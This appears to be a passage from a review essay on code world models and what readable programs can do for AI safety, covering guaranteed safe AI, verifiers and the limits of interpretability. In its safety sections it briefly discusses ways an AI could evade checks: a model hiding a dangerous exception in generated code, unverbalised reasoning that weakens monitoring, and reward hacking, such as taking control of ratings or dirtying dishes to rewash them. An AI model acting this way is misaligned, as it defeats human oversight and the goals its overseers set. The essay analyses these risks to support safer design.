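That last claim now looks too strong. In *Mind-Studio*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model write one complete program for each of four Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the program correctly predicted the player's position after the chosen action 48.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% for PoE-World. The agent also reached five of eight subgoals.

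These numbers make the gap between the two systems look clearer than it is. Dong and colleagues tested predictions of the player's exact position after eight frames, so their 0.3% is not comparable with the 31% that PoE-World scored on single observations. They also replaced PoE-World's planner, which had not finished within their time limit. Mind-Studio was given a file describing each game, including the coordinates of the maze walls in Montezuma's Revenge, and it still took its objects from the game's memory. The strength of the language model probably matters too. Mind-Studio's main results used a model with 480 billion parameters, while *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) found that a model with 7 billion wrote no working programs for worlds with more than about eight interacting rules.

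*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) extended WorldCoder so that the language model also writes the code that finds objects in the rendered image. Courtis and colleagues tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. With OPINE-World, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20 of 25 games, and its score, which measures how efficiently an agent plays compared with people, rose from 1.5% to 78.4%. The choice of language model matters too, since they note that GPT-5.6 Sol scores 4.6 times as high as Claude Opus 4.8 when each plays without such a system.

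OPINE-World also keeps written notes alongside its code. The notes record unresolved questions, rejected explanations and the observations behind each hypothesis, information that WorldCoder's code does not give a reader. They are meant to help the language model, which learned new games with fewer actions when it had them. Courtis and colleagues did not test whether the notes help people.

Their experiments on code structure also measured how much of the program the language model had to rewrite when the rules of one game changed. Putting each type of object's rules in a separate class, a common way to organize code, gave the least accurate predictions because many effects involve several objects at once. A more flexible structure gave the most accurate predictions and needed the least rewriting when one local rule changed. When a new level added several mechanics, all the structures needed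 a similar amount of rewriting.

OPINE-World still assumes a deterministic world that changes in discrete steps. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) applies code world models to continuous movement, with mixed results. Planning with its learned code succeeded 72% of the time on Reacher, a simulated robot-arm task, compared with 100% with the true physics engine. The gap was also large on an object-pushing task, where contact is hard to model. The system closed most of that gap by checking some of its predictions against the physics engine.

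## What readable programs can and cannot do for AI safety

Ellis does not appear to have taken a public position on the risks of advanced AI, and the safety arguments come from other researchers. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez (2025) argues that combining neural networks with symbolic methods can make AI more reliable, and says that the opacity of AI development contributes to fears of existential risk. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives a much more detailed proposal. Its 17 authors include Joshua Tenenbaum, Ellis's doctoral supervisor.

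### Auditing, correcting and checking

Suppose a household robot plans with a code world model that contains this rule:

```
if action == "microwave":
    item.temperature = "hot"
```

Someone who reads the program before anyone uses the robot can see that the rule makes no exception for metal. They can add a rule that metal in a microwave starts a fire, and it will apply to every metal object, including ones the robot has never encountered. To fix the same gap in a neural network, developers would usually have to retrain it on examples and then test whether the fix worked for other metal objects.

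Before the robot acts, a checker can also run its plan through the corrected world-model program and reject the plan if the program predicts a fire. This works without anyone having to understand the part of the robot that made the plan.

Dalrymple and colleagues build their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, around this kind of check. It has three components:

- **World model:** predicts what the AI's outputs would do to the world.
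- **Safety specification:** describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier:** proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

The AI itself can remain an opaque neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest that a readable world model may be easier to build than a readable agent. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than any program that plays chess well, but Dalrymple and colleagues leave open how often this holds in other domains.

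"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each kind would provide. A black-box simulator ranks near the bottom, and a model that human experts have fully audited ranks well above it. The paper suggests having language models write such models as programs, and cites WorldCoder as an example. It cites LILO for the idea that these programs could be "interpretable by default", and DreamCoder as related work on program synthesis. It says predictive accuracy will probably be one of the main difficulties.

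A short calculation shows why accuracy matters so much. Suppose the verifier has proved that a plan of n steps is safe according to the world model, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The plan is then safe in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

If the model is wrong on 1% of steps, a proof covering 100 steps guarantees only a 37% chance of safety. Raising that chance to 99% would require an error rate of about one in 10,000 steps. PoE-World is far from that rate, since it got most frames of Montezuma's Revenge at least partly wrong. Many of its errors would not matter for safety, but somebody would have to show which ones.

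Ellis's systems provide a world model and a planner but no safety specification or verifier, and the newer code world models still describe games and simulations. Verification may be advancing faster. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists a post saying that language models are making formal verification of software feasible at a much larger scale. That would help with the proofs, but their value would still depend on the accuracy of the world model.

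The main alternative is to inspect the neural networks that developers already use. Lindsey reports that it has proven difficult to explain a network's mechanisms completely. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is more hopeful, and proposes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* the working hypothesis that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in an older image network were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture. But knowing what single neurons respond to is not enough to predict what a network will do, just as reading one of PoE-World's experts is not enough to predict a whole frame.

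### Opaque parts around the program

A correct rule does not help if the robot's vision system mistakes a steel mug for a ceramic one. The plan would pass the check, and the mug would still start a fire. PoE-World and OPINE-World have an easier task because they find objects in a game's memory or on its screen. A kitchen robot would normally rely on a neural network to see.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that designers can sometimes define safety for a whole system even when they can't define it for each part. They can define safe driving, for example, without formally defining correct object recognition. The world model can also represent uncertainty. If the mug might be steel rather than ceramic, the verifier can reject the plan unless it is safe for both. This makes the robot safer but less useful, because it won't heat many ceramic mugs.

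They also recommend watching for signs that the world model is wrong while the system is running, and switching to a trusted backup if any appear. WorldCoder already watches for wrong predictions, but it repairs its program and carries on instead of switching to a backup.

The language model that writes the code is opaque too, and language models now do much of what DreamCoder's explicit library once did. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system from Ellis's group in which a language model writes Python using a library that people wrote by hand. The paper mentions automatic library growth only as a possible next step.

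An opaque model that writes code is less of a problem than an opaque vision system. People can read and test the finished code without trusting the model that wrote it, and the code can then run without that model. But this protection depends on how carefully they check, and a program as long as PoE-World's has plenty of room for a language model to hide a dangerous exception.

Checkers could also read the language model's written reasoning, but that reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey writes that Anthropic and others are increasingly concerned that models will do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. That makes it more important to check the code itself.

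Researchers have also tried turning neural networks into programs. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues trained small networks on 62 algorithmic tasks and automatically converted what the networks had learned into Python. Their method solved 32 of the tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 could not solve. Because the networks were small and had exact procedures to recover, the result is weak evidence that the method would work on a network that recognizes mugs.

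### Tasks that resist explicit programs

Some tasks may have no short program that a person could read. Li and colleagues tested this on ARC, a set of puzzles that each show a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

They trained the same language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, in two ways. For induction, the model learned to write a Python program that reproduces the example pairs, and running the program on the new grid gave the answer. For transduction, it learned to output the answer directly. The training puzzles came from programs that people had written for 160 ARC tasks. Language models varied and recombined these programs to make more puzzles. The largest training set had 400,000 puzzles.

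The table shows the best results on 400 validation puzzles, with two attempts at each.

| Solver | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Induction | 38.00% |
| Transduction | 43.00% |
| Both combined | 56.75% |
| Average person | 60.2% |
| Best person | 97.8% |

The two methods tended to solve different puzzles. To check that this was not chance, Li and colleagues trained many smaller versions from different random starting points. These versions tended to solve the same puzzles only when they used the same method. On a separate set of puzzles sorted by concept, programs did better at counting, and direct prediction did better at perceptual judgments, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or vertical.

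*ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a report on that year's ARC competition, describes the same pattern among the entries. The best systems using only one of the methods scored around 40%, and all the top scores came from systems that combined them. Ellis and co-author Zenna Tavares also discussed the benefits of combining the two methods in Machine Learning Street Talk's *How Machines Learn to Ignore the Noise (Kevin Ellis + Zenna Tavares)* (2025).

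A combined system can still be partly transparent. Li and colleagues' version tries induction first and uses direct prediction only if no program reproduces the examples. An operator could therefore see which answers come with a program and treat the others with more caution. The operator would still need to check the answers that come with programs, because in one experiment about 9% of the programs that fitted the examples gave the wrong answer on the new grid. Someone reading the programs might catch some of these mistakes.

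Li and colleagues suggest a closer combination, in which programs use neural networks as their basic operations. This could make programs more capable but less transparent. A line such as `if looks_horizontal(shape)` is easy to read, but if `looks_horizontal` is a neural network, the reader can't tell what it will return for an unusual shape.

These results show that writing a program instead of answering directly can change which problems a system solves, even when the underlying network is the same. They are from 2024 and used a small model, so they do not establish which tasks are beyond programs written by today's language models.

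### Concepts without names

Even when a program works, its concepts may not match any that people have. Ellis and colleagues could name many of DreamCoder's functions because the tasks came from familiar subjects such as physics and list processing. A system that modelled an economy might instead discover a quantity that predicts prices well but matches no concept economists have. A reader could follow the arithmetic in `if f_212(market) > 0.7` without knowing what `f_212` represents, and so could not judge whether the rule would hold in a crisis.

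In the ARC experiments, Li and colleagues' models beat people on the puzzles that people found hardest, but did worse than people on the easiest ones. The researchers suggest that some rules are simple to write in code but very hard for people to discover. This is weak evidence that people could not read the programs, because discovering a rule is harder than understanding one that somebody else has written down.

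Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this objection. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, and say there may sometimes be a fundamental trade-off between the two. They suggest using models that make less specific predictions. For example, a self-driving car's world model could allow for the driver ahead braking, swerving or continuing, without predicting which. The verifier would then check that the car's plan is safe in all three cases. Such a model is easy to read, but if it allows for everything people might do, hardly any plan will pass the check.

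They also suggest favouring theories that a system can translate into ordinary language and back with little error. This is stricter than asking only for a description. LILO's false description of its polygon function would probably fail this test, because code written from it would double the length of the sides. But a description could pass and still be too long or too strange for a person to understand.

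### Readable goals

A robot with a perfect world model can still have a harmful goal, and its correct predictions will make it better at achieving that goal. WorldCoder's reward function is also code, so a person can at least read its planner's goal. This is an advantage over reward models learned from data, which Dalrymple and colleagues note are typically not interpretable.

It also helps with another problem they describe, in which a system fails to adopt the goal its designers specified. An AI trained to earn good ratings from people, for example, might learn to take control of the ratings. A planner that gets its goal from a line of code has fewer ways to acquire a different one. This advantage disappears if developers use the world model to train a neural network, as Piriyakulkij and colleagues did with PoE-World.

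A goal can be easy to read and still be wrong. Suppose the household robot's reward function is:

```
reward = number_of_dishes_washed
```

The line looks reasonable, but the robot could earn more by dirtying clean dishes and washing them again. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that the problem matters most for systems that plan well, since they are better at finding such loopholes. With an explicit planner, people can check the plans for loopholes before the robot carries them out. A person is likely to spot a plan to dirty the dishes, but may miss a subtler loophole in a plan with thousands of steps.

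A safety specification can reduce the pressure to keep optimizing. Dalrymple and colleagues require a specification that a system can satisfy completely, so that the system gains nothing by going further. "Every dish is clean by eight o'clock" meets this requirement, but a reward for each dish washed does not.

General concepts such as harm are much harder to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues outline a definition that gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1 and compares it with a default. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and another action would have led to a better one. With a default of 0.6, serving scalding tea that scores 0.4 causes harm if serving warm tea would have scored 0.7. Anyone can follow this calculation, which makes it easier to challenge. But someone still has to choose the default and the values, and people will disagree about them. Dalrymple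 and colleagues call the definition only a starting point.

### The cost in capability

AlexNot, a 2026 program-learning system with no neural networks, shows how much capability a developer may have to give up for full readability. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents the system, which Case and Danger built to solve ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of ARC whose puzzles usually combine two or more hidden rules. AlexNot searches for programs that compress the example grids as much as possible, repeatedly varying and selecting candidates with the help of built-in pattern detectors. Case and Danger describe its reasoning as "100% human-readable".

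AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test (quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz that month). A difference in puzzle sets could not explain the gap of more than 80 percentage points. The two scores may come from different sets, since ARC Prize also has semi-private and private ones, but the sets are similar in difficulty, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report*.

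Case and Danger compare AlexNot with the winners of the 2025 ARC contest, which limited entrants' computing power. ARC Prize lists the top three scores as 24.0%, 16.5% and 12.6% on the private set, at about $0.20 per puzzle. AlexNot's score would have put it third. It uses 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, which costs $0.000035, making it more than 5,000 times cheaper than those entries. When Case and Danger combined it with NVARC, the neural system that won the contest, the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

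Case and Danger argue that systems with more symbolic reasoning could improve AI security because people can inspect and verify that reasoning. They add that such systems could counter the concentration of power in AI because the systems run on hardware that many people already have. The cost advantage is clear for these puzzles, but AlexNot's low score leaves open whether that advantage would hold on harder work. Cheap and widely available AI would also be harder to keep from people who want to misuse it. Case and Danger present AlexNot as a proof of concept for hybrid systems and do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

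Most of the gap comes from giving up neural networks, not from using programs. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes a system from the company Poetiq that uses GPT-5.2 to write code for each ARC puzzle, then runs the code, checks it and fixes any errors. A developer can therefore get a readable program for each answer without giving up a strong language model, but the model that writes the program is still opaque.
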